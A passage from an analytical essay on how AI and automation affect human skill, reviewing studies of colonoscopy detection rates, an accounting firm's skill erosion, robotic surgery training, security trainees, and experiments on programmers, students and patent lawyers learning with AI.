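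The results from AI-on days add to the doubt. With the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 patients, still below the 28.4 per cent rate before it was introduced. A change in patients would explain why both later figures were low, but so would a decline in the doctors' own searching, if the AI made up for only half of it. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They add that trials of these tools usually compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones by doctors who also use AI, so if using AI makes doctors worse without it, the trials exaggerate its benefit.

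The size of the fall varied greatly between the centres. Their published figures imply these rates for colonoscopies without AI:

| Centre | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |

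The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean: a centre that had an unusually good autumn by luck will probably do worse in winter whatever tools it uses. Luck explains the average fall less well, since good and bad luck should roughly cancel out across centres. The result also depends heavily on a few people, as the rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

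Critics also point to the short period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues deliberately chose three months because doctors' skills might change for many other reasons over several years. They argue that very experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in so short a time without an outside cause. That is a fair defence against one objection, but it also makes it more surprising that AI could change their skills so quickly.

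The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials to test whether the effect is real. Their caution seems right. The detection rate fell, and AI may well have been the reason, but the study can't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed that winter.

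### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than an adenoma, which takes a laboratory result to confirm.

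| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was switched off, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

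Pedersen and colleagues think the study design may explain the difference. When researchers measured unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, which did not improve their detection rate.

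The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. An average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and less experienced doctors might have improved in that time anyway, so the unchanged rate could hide a loss of skill.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved even without the AI, while weaker ones stayed the same. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

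*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the boxes may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have had a higher risk of cancer that the matching didn't account for. But the letter identifies a real weakness in the detection rate. A doctor who finds one tiny adenoma scores the same as one who finds a large one, so the rate could hold steady while doctors became worse at finding the more serious growths.

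### Trainees who learned with the boxes

These studies mostly concern skill loss, because the doctors had learned to find polyps before they had AI. The closest evidence on missed skill formation comes from Orzeszko and colleagues, who examined the records of six new endoscopists in Kraków. Three had trained with the same AI tool that the Polish centres used and three without it, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did afterwards without AI.

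The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others, and sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, in 12.5 per cent against 7.1. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking so many of the AI's boxes, including the false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The trainees also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, though inspection times were missing for 38 per cent of patients.

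The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, three in each group. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 per cent. A standard deviation of six percentage points would fit that range, and with that much variation, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by about four points on average. One talented doctor in the AI group could account for most of the observed gap. The trainees also had different mentors, and nobody recorded how well they detected adenomas during training.

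So the study is weak evidence that AI helps beginners learn, but it shows that people can train with such a tool and still meet the standard without it. These trainees carried out the procedure themselves, unlike many trainee surgeons who work alongside a robot. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI raised detection while it was switched on. It identifies how endoscopists later perform without AI as the priority for research.

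### The accountants and the missing figures

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) found the case they describe in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* by accident. In November 2016, they were interviewing staff about automation at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task they had once known how to do.

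The task was to keep track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which a company keeps for years. Accountants spread an asset's cost over its life, but the country's tax rules often produce different yearly amounts from its accounting rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and in the first year writes off €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 in its tax return. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward, and do the same for every other asset. Small mistakes build up over the years and become hard to trace.

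In 2008 the firm bought software that did all this. The accountants entered the prices and chose a method, and the software calculated the amounts and produced a report laid out like the tax form. In 2015 senior managers dropped it because they wanted a single system for all accounting. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not add up. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of amounts. One accountant said they "didn't even know" the old software had been recording them. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the software to correct the reports.

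### How reliance fed on itself

From 25 interviews with 16 people at the firm, the software company and a professional association, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues worked out how this had happened. They describe a loop:

1. The task was tedious and the software did it well, so the accountants relied on it.
2. Year after year the reports were right, and the accountants stopped worrying. One said that there had been "no danger", because the software worked.
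3. They paid less attention. The software could explain how it had reached its figures, but they rarely looked. They stopped keeping up with changes in tax law, and one recalled tuning out during training. They also sent reports to the tax agency without checking them, and when the agency had questions, one accountant pasted in the answers that the software suggested.
4. Their understanding weakened, partly because they forgot what they had known and partly because they did not learn the new rules.
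5. Doing the task by hand would now have been harder than it was in 2008, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

As long as the software was running, the accountants' work looked good. They produced correct reports in less time, and the tax agency had fewer questions for them.

Their managers were caught in a second loop. At the start they saw some risk and made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and passing on the knowledge. But as results improved, they saw no reason to insist on more. They encouraged the other accountants to attend training but did not require it, and nobody tested what those accountants knew. When senior managers decided to drop the software, they did not realise how much the staff depended on it. The one accountant with up-to-date knowledge disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. The head of the unit, who knew the subject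 well, later asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, and was told they came from the software's report.

The accountants did regain their skills. They studied the law and the old software's manual, and used the software's records to work out how it had calculated the amounts. The managers made training compulsory and had staff write instructions for the task. The people interviewed said things were clearly improving by mid-2017.

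For the firm, seven years of saved time might still have outweighed a difficult year or two, though Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not try to calculate this. But the accountants were legally responsible for reports they could no longer check, so even if the firm had kept the software, an error in it could have gone unnoticed.

The account relies on memory, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested them in 2008. Two of the four had joined around the time the software arrived and had never mastered the harder cases, so some of the skill that the researchers describe as eroded had never formed. The researchers also chose this firm because its staff had run into trouble, and they would have been less likely to notice a firm whose staff coped well. By contrast, Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study of a call centre where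 workers were still faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had been before they had it.

### Attention or skill?

The Polish study measured a change in performance but not its cause. The accounting study explains in detail how skills declined at one firm, but it didn't measure the decline and can't show how common the loop is. Neither study can fill the gap in the other, because the accountants' decline took seven years, whereas the endoscopists' detection rate fell within about three months. Doctors with almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in that time.

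If AI did cause the fall, lower attention is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the tool. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less while AI was on. The doctors would then have reached the third step of the accountants' loop but not the fourth. Lower attention would also fit the Norwegian result, since attention could recover soon after the AI was gone.

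A trial could test whether the problem was attention or skill. Researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to start using AI immediately or six months later, and compare the two groups' detection rates without it. They could then permanently withdraw the tool from the first group. Detection should recover within days if the problem was attention, but take weeks of practice to recover if it was skill. Recording inspection times and eye movements would help show what had changed.

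Van de Sande and colleagues doubt that such a decline is necessarily harmful. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put their effort into other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it safe as long as hospitals preserve enough unaided ability for when the AI fails or misleads. To maintain that ability, they recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without the AI. Their argument is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

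The accounting software is a closer comparison for a SOC than the endoscopy tool. Doctors using the endoscopy tool see a green box but still look at the whole image, while the accountants received a finished report and no longer saw the work behind it. The assistant at the American university also produces a finished report, but analysts there rejected about a third of its recommendations, whereas the accountants had long since stopped checking.

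## Surgical trainees: when the expert no longer needs a second pair of hands

Surgical robots automate much less than the accounting software did, because the surgeon still controls every movement of the instruments. But a surgeon with a robot can do nearly all of an operation alone, and as a result trainees at leading American teaching hospitals lost most of their chances to practice.

### Four hands in the patient

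American surgeons train for at least five years after medical school as residents, doctors who learn by working in a hospital. *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators* (Beane, 2022) describes how they learned before surgical robots were introduced. The resident often made the first incision, sealed blood vessels and exposed the organ before the senior surgeon came in. The main part of the operation usually took four hands, so even a surgeon with no interest in teaching had to let the resident work. The resident suctioned blood and moved tissue while the surgeon operated, and gradually took the lead as their skill grew. After the main part, the surgeon left and the resident closed the wound.

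The da Vinci robot, which US regulators approved in 2000, has four arms that hold a camera and instruments inside the patient. One surgeon controls all four from a console about five metres away. The resident either stands beside the patient, clearing away smoke and fluid, or watches from a second console if there is one. The surgeon could lend the resident a single arm, but InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports that Beane never saw this happen. Surgeons were reluctant to hand over all four, because a resident works more slowly and more time under anaesthetic is riskier for the patient.

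### Fifteen minutes out of four hours

Beane studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara. For his 2019 paper "Shadow Learning", he watched 94 operations lasting a total of 478 hours at five hospitals. He then interviewed people at 13 more top teaching hospitals, including senior surgeons and residents the surgeons considered high-performing or average.

*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) reports that a typical resident would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic prostate operation, about 6 per cent of the time. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes Beane's estimate that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery than in traditional surgery.

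The practice residents did get was also worse. Surgeons corrected them constantly, in front of the whole team, and could take back control by tapping a screen. A resident who made a mistake in open surgery still had something to do, but at the console they could only sit and think about it, "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap", as one resident put it in Beane (2018), *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*.

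Beane's thesis, *Operating in the shadows* (2017), reports that "only a very few" residents became confident and competent with a surgical robot. The rest still finished training legally entitled to operate with it. Beane relied on observation and interviews, so his study is better evidence of how residents learned than of how many did. He also chose top hospitals, and notes that surgeons at middle-ranking ones were under less pressure to finish quickly and more willing to hand over the controls.

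### How some residents learned anyway

The residents who succeeded did so by bending the norms of medical training, mostly out of sight. Beane calls this shadow learning and describes three forms of it.

Some trainees specialised early. They looked for research projects or mentors that would get them near a robot, often while still in medical school. They neglected other subjects, though most were heading for jobs that required general skills. They might need those skills even in robotic surgery, because a surgeon who accidentally cuts a vein may have to detach the robot quickly and open the patient up.

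Others spent long hours with simulators and recordings. One resident watched a one-hour video of a procedure about 200 times. The simulator software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening, when the operating room was empty. Most hospitals required only about four hours of simulator practice a year. Many of the public videos showed operations in which nothing went wrong, and some senior surgeons thought the simulators included too few complications. Residents therefore got little practice at recovering from mistakes.

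The remaining route was to operate with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some residents worked under star surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others moved temporarily to departments where the senior surgeons knew less about robots than the residents' usual teachers did. These surgeons trusted residents from elite programmes and sometimes asked for their advice. The residents were often nervous, but they told Beane that they learned by struggling.

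These routes were unfair to other residents because surgeons gave more console time to those who already operated well, which left less for those who needed it most. The lightly supervised cases also put patients at risk, since a surgeon with little robotic experience is less likely to notice a resident's poor work. Beane did not measure whether patients were harmed. He cites a review of 50 randomised trials in which robotic surgery had about the same outcomes as other methods, but those trials did not compare well-trained surgeons with poorly trained ones.

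### Courses, consoles and certificates

Hospitals and professional bodies have since tried to provide an official route. At Stanford, residents must complete online modules, laboratory sessions, simulator exercises and bedside cases before they sit at an active console. According to Stanford Medicine's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum*, the director wanted the programme to be "fair, transparent, and learner-driven". Such a programme could reduce favouritism, but official courses also take time. In *Conception and prospective multicentric validation of a Robotic Surgery Training Curriculum (RoSTraC)*, which tested a course at several hospitals, 75 per cent of participants said they had done the training mainly in their free time. A resident with small children may find that as hard as staying late to use the simulator.

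Credentialing has moved more slowly. The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, treats robotics as an "enabling technology" rather than a separate discipline, and includes its principles in the core curriculum. A resident can know these principles without being able to operate with a robot. According to *Review Committee for Surgery Update* (Srivastava and Fox, 2026), the organisation that accredits American training programmes now asks general surgery residents whether their programme has prepared them, or will by graduation, for robotic procedures. The answers may reveal weak programmes, but they are the residents' own opinions of their training.

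A second console makes it easier for the surgeon to hand over control and take it back. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies. The only randomised trial involved 40 medical students tying knots, and a second console made no significant difference to their speed. In a comparison of 126 hysterectomies, surgeons in advanced training spent a median of 54 minutes at the controls with two consoles and 39 minutes with one. Complications occurred in 5 of 49 operations with two consoles and 4 of 77 with one, which is too small a sample to rule out a real increase.

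Many trainees don't have this equipment. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, a survey of 735 Italian trainees and young surgeons, 46 per cent had a second console at their centre and 42 per cent had no usable simulation software. *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents* found that 127 of 148 Dutch surgical residents had never been the main surgeon at the console.

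### Has training recovered?

The robot records who is at the controls, so researchers need not rely on what surgeons and residents remember. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, studied a community training programme in Cincinnati. In 66 operations, the residents' median share of console time was between 51 and 75 per cent, far more than Beane described. But residents chose which operations to report, and almost all of the 66 came from senior residents. In the few that junior residents reported, their median share was at most 25 per cent. The most common operation was hernia repair, which the researchers counted as simple.

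*Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) found that trainees got much less practice at Ohio State University. It analysed 59 operations from 2022 and 2023 in which surgeons removed part of a lung. The hospital had already adopted most of the reforms. Every operation used two consoles, and every trainee had earned a certificate from the robot's maker, assisted at ten operations and passed 13 simulator modules. Yet senior trainees accounted for only 23 per cent of the time spent actively using the instruments, and junior trainees for 2 per cent. Seniors did at least half of the operation in 6 of their 42 cases.

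These figures may make the training look worse than it was. Four of the eight senior trainees were specialising in another field, and the researchers left out the simplest lung operations. They also report informally that teaching improved after the department saw the results. Operations with a larger trainee share were not significantly longer or more expensive, though they involved slightly more bleeding. This weakens the case for keeping trainees away from the controls, unless surgeons mainly let them operate on easier patients.

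The robot may not be the only cause either. Guo and colleagues cite a study of American veterans' hospitals in which the share of chest operations done mainly by residents fell from 3.7 per cent in 2004 to 0.5 per cent in 2019. Residents' share also fell in most of the other specialties studied. Still, the Ohio State results show that trainees can be prepared and have their own console, yet not get to operate. Training seems to have recovered for simple operations in some programmes, but not across robotic surgery as a whole.

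### What the surgeon no longer needed

The robot removed the surgeon's need for the resident without automating the operation. In open surgery, letting the resident work was part of getting the operation done, but with the robot it became an extra task that slowed the surgeon down. A second console makes teaching easier but doesn't make the resident necessary, which may be why adding one made so little difference at Ohio State.

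The star surgeons are a useful test of this explanation. They used the same robots as everyone else, but their residents got plenty of practice because the surgeons could not operate in two rooms at once.

When a surgeon no longer needs a resident's help, a hospital can at least limit how much time teaching takes. According to MDedge, the surgeon Cerfolio divided the removal of a lobe of the lung into 19 steps and gave residents a time limit for each, 80 minutes in all. The surgeon knows in advance how much time a resident can use, and the resident can start with the easier steps. Over time, residents completed more of the steps within the limits.

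### A senior tester with ten agents

Penetration testers never needed juniors quite as surgeons did, because one tester could often do a whole job alone. Companies needed juniors mainly because they had more work than their senior staff could do. A senior would give a junior the scans, the access checks and the first draft of the report, and then correct the results.

If AI agents do those jobs, the junior loses both the tasks and the senior's reason to involve them. Surgical residents mainly lost the surgeon's reason to involve them. A junior who watches a senior run agents is much like a resident at the second console. They can see what happens and ask questions, but they don't make decisions.

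Beane describes a similar case from Callen Anthony's research at an investment bank. Junior analysts collected reports from software that helped value companies, and senior partners interpreted the reports alone. One group did the analysis together instead. The work took longer, and the juniors made mistakes that were hard to catch. But they learned how to value a company from start to finish, and the group discovered that different software packages sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart. A senior tester who reviewed the agents' findings with a junior would also lose time, but might notice more of the agents' errors.

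After the agents have finished, a junior tester can at least practise on a copy of the client's application without endangering anyone. It is still unclear who would pay for those hours.

Agents could also create a new need for juniors. A senior responsible for ten agents working for ten clients is like the star surgeon with several operating rooms, and can't check everything. A junior could do some of the checking, starting with findings that are easy to reproduce. But the company could give that work to another agent instead, and a beginner might miss a subtle mistake. If only experienced staff end up doing the checking, juniors are no better off.

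### Home labs, contests and bug bounties

Many people already learn security outside work by setting up home labs (small networks of practice machines), entering capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, or taking part in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their systems. These resemble the residents' unofficial routes, but security professionals accept them openly and they need much less equipment. Anyone with an ordinary computer can practise on a home lab at any hour, whereas residents had to wait for an empty operating room.

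Home labs and capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are the closest security equivalents of surgical simulators and recordings. Some of the testers Happe and Cito interviewed credited CTFs with part of their intuition. But CTF puzzles always have a planted solution, while a tester at work has to decide when an odd response means nothing. Published solutions often omit the failed attempts, much as the surgical videos omitted the complications. These routes probably help future penetration testers more than future SOC analysts, who also need to learn how often different events occur on their employer's network.

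Bug bounties are more like the lightly supervised operations, because beginners work on real systems with no senior colleague watching. The company has agreed to the testing and sets its limits, which protects its customers better than the residents' arrangements protected patients, but a careless beginner can still disrupt a live system. As in paid tests, newcomers rarely hear about the flaws they missed. They also compete with people who use AI agents, and some programmes, such as cURL's, have closed.

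All three favour people with free time, and bounties also favour those who can work without guaranteed pay. An employer that hires on contest results may be rewarding free time as well as talent, just as surgeons gave more console time to residents who had already found a way to practise. People who specialise early may also miss the two or three years of general IT work that Happe and Cito's interviewees recommended.

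AI agents have also changed practice at home. The surgical simulator could not tie the knots for the resident, but an agent can solve a whole puzzle while the learner watches. Yao, who cites Beane's study as a precedent, argues that generative AI displaces learners in the same way even when they practise alone. The learner can now choose whether to do the work, and the finished solution doesn't show whether they did.

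## Programmers, lawyers and students: experiments on learning with AI

To measure how AI affects what learners can do alone, researchers randomly assign some to work with AI and others to work without it, then test everyone without it. Random assignment spreads talent and earlier experience about evenly across the two groups, so if one group does clearly better, AI is the most likely reason. The studies of the CTF beginner and the trainee endoscopists in Kraków had no random assignment.

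Many experiments on AI at work measure how people perform with the tool but do not test them without it afterwards. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and found that ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent, with weaker writers gaining most. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a fuller design, used with medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China. Some had AI during training, some during the diagnostic task, some during both and some during neither. This design can show how well people who trained with AI perform without it. It can also show whether people who trained without AI later make better use of it, which may matter more to an employer whose staff nearly always have it.

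### Developers and an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers. They all used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They each completed two short coding tasks with Trio. Half the engineers could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

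The engineers who had used AI learned less, averaging 50 per cent on the quiz against 67 per cent for the others. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of this research, gives the gap as 0.74 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores vary. This places the average AI user at roughly the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

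The gap was widest on debugging questions. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how the library fails. Security testers and analysts need a similar ability when they check an agent's work.

Shen and Tamkin also studied recordings of the AI users' screens and identified six ways of working. In three of them, engineers' scores averaged below 40 per cent. These engineers had the assistant write everything, started with questions but ended up handing over the work, or relied on it to find and fix their errors. In the other three, scores averaged at least 65 per cent, about the same as for engineers working without AI. These engineers asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood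 the result.

The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether asking for explanations protects learning. An engineer who already found this kind of programming easy, or who badly wanted to learn it, might both ask better questions and score higher. Random assignment supports only the comparison between engineers with and without AI. Each group of AI users also had only two to seven people. To test whether explanations help, researchers would have to give some participants an assistant that provides explanations but does not write the code.

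### Answers or hints

Bastani and colleagues (2025) came close to that experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics and then sat an exam without AI. During practice, one group had a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third had neither.

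Students with the ordinary chatbot got practice grades 48 per cent higher than the group without AI, but exam grades 17 per cent lower. Students with the tutor got practice grades 127 per cent higher, and their exam grades did not differ detectably from those of the group without AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI had scored 30 out of 100 on both parts, those with the ordinary chatbot would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and those with the tutor about 68 and 30.

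The tutor therefore seems to have prevented the harm, but it did not measurably improve exam grades, even though it more than doubled practice grades. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both groups with AI were learning faster. A SOC manager who judges analysts' learning by the number of tickets they close could make the same mistake.

The two chatbots differed in more than whether they gave answers. The tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot got only about half of the problems right. Its users may have done poorly on the exam partly because they had studied wrong solutions. Researchers could now repeat the trial with a model that reliably gets school mathematics right, and any remaining gap in exam results would be better evidence of the value of hints.

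Other trials differ on whether AI access helps or harms on average. Fan reports that Liu and colleagues (2026), in trials with 1,222 participants, found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations in later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

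These averages may partly reflect the mix of participants. Suppose that people who ask for explanations gain 10 points and people who ask for answers lose 10. A class in which 70 per cent ask for explanations will gain 4 points on average, and one in which 30 per cent do so will lose 4. Both trials' results could therefore be accurate for their own participants. But people again chose how to use the assistant, so neither trial shows what would happen if a teacher persuaded those who ask for answers to ask for explanations instead.

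### Three months with patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to a junior's working life, which followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for about three months. A patent lawyer describes an invention and writes the claims, which define what the patent protects. The work suits a study of judgement because a harmless-looking word such as "essential" can narrow a claim and leave the client without protection years later.

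The trial with lawyers tested InFlow, an unreleased AI tool from Google Labs. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the trial, says InFlow could rewrite passages, comment on a draft from an editor's or expert's viewpoint, and search for inconsistencies. Its main chat model switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro during the study. The researchers randomly gave 90 lawyers access and had the other 43 wait until the trial ended.

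After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted a patent from fictional notes, and those with access to the AI used it. Attorneys at an independent firm marked the drafts without knowing who had used it. AI improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) improved more than seniors.

For the final task, everyone worked without AI and corrected a patent draft full of errors. Seniors who had spent three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Among juniors, the tool made no difference on average, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that those who had used it got more strong scores and more low ones. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the work for others.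 Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in comments to Lichtenberg for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* (2026).

This conclusion depends on very few juniors. The figures that Park gives imply the following numbers for the final task:

| Lawyers | Had used AI | Had not used AI | Average effect of AI on unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
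| Senior | 45 | 22 | +0.45 standard deviations |
| Junior | 17 | 7 | None |

A simple comparison of 17 people with 7 has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or an equally large loss. The margin for the difference between the two groups' gains is about one standard deviation, more than twice the difference itself. Adjusting for firm and experience may narrow these margins, but probably not enough to show that seniors benefit more. The finding that juniors' results spread out depends on the same 24 people.

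The researchers had originally allowed for up to 350 participants and planned to have lawyers correct drafts at the start of the trial as well as the end, according to its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025). Testing juniors without AI at the start would have shown which were already good, and so whether AI had widened the gap in skill between them.

Lichtenberg reports that Google paid for the trial, employed six of the seven researchers and was a client of all the firms. A company promoting its product is unlikely to have wanted the result on juniors, which is some reason to trust that result. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that three months is too short to establish the effect on a career.

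The senior lawyers may have improved because they had practised something close to what the final task measured. AI had written the faulty draft in that task, and lawyers with access to the tool had presumably spent much of the three months reading and correcting AI-written text. If that explains the gain, it shows that experienced people can get better at finding an AI's errors by working with it, but not that they became better lawyers in general. That skill might still be very useful to senior security testers and analysts who supervise AI agents.

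### When AI replaces practice

Yao distinguishes two modes of learning with AI, substitute and complement. In the substitute mode, the learner gives the task to the AI instead of practicing it. In the complement mode, the learner still does the work, while the AI explains, gives hints or checks the result.

Yao expresses this as an equation, *z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), in which *z* is unaided skill, *e* is the learner's effort and *a* is the amount of AI use. Effort builds skill, and AI use increases the skill gained from each hour of effort. But AI use without effort builds no skill, so *L*(0, *a*) = 0.

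One function that fits these conditions is *L* = *e*(1 + *a*). If *a* is 0.5, ten hours of practice produce 10 units of skill without AI and 15 with it. But AI also makes it easy to put in less effort. A learner who does only five hours of real work with AI gains 7.5 units, less than someone who does ten hours without it. In this example, AI helps only learners who keep up more than two-thirds of their effort. A helpful tool can therefore leave people less skilled even if they never hand over the whole task.

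The model's assumption that people learn nothing unless they make an effort themselves is probably too strict, since someone who reads a good solution can pick up part of it. Yao accepts that people can learn from reviewing work they delegated, as long as the review takes effort.

### Ten thousand competitive programmers

Yao looked for the two modes outside a laboratory by following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for a rating, and nobody there can check who uses AI. Some users also competed in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students. Contestants cannot use AI in the supervised finals of either contest, and the qualifying rounds have similar restrictions.

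Yao could not observe AI use directly, so the study looked for signs of it in how people submitted code. People who write their own code often submit it, find an error and resubmit. Those who paste in AI-written code may succeed at the first attempt but, if it fails, may not know how to fix it quickly. Yao therefore combined three measures into a score for AI-style practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure.

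Among users with no link to either contest, those who scored one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, a modest shortfall given that the average gain across all users was 300. Among users who had reached one of the contests, the score had no clear relationship with rating. At the ICPC finals, contestants who had taken up competitive programming after mid-2021, when GitHub launched its Copilot coding assistant, did slightly better if they had moved towards AI-style practice. The published figures imply that their teams solved about 0.12 more problems for each standard deviation of change, compared with an average of 4.8 problems per team.

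Yao argues that the qualifying rounds removed people who had let AI replace their practice, leaving those who had used it to support their own work. The results fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. The ICPC result for recent entrants comes from 67 people, is small enough to be chance, and uses a score that each contestant shared with two teammates. The difference between the two groups on Codeforces only just reached statistical significance, and could almost vanish if the users who stopped practising differed from those who stayed.

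The measure of AI use is also doubtful. Practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. When Yao compared users at the same stage of their careers, those who joined shortly before Copilot solved as many problems on the first attempt as those who joined after it. The shift was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first answer. Some users may have tested their code more carefully before submitting it.

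Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), whose work Fan summarises, found a similar pattern in 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform that adapts its exercises to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. They did worse in supervised tests of what they remembered but better in unsupervised tests. The supervised results could have worsened for other reasons, but it would be hard to explain why the unsupervised results improved at the same time unless many students were using AI.

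### Chess computers and call-centre outages

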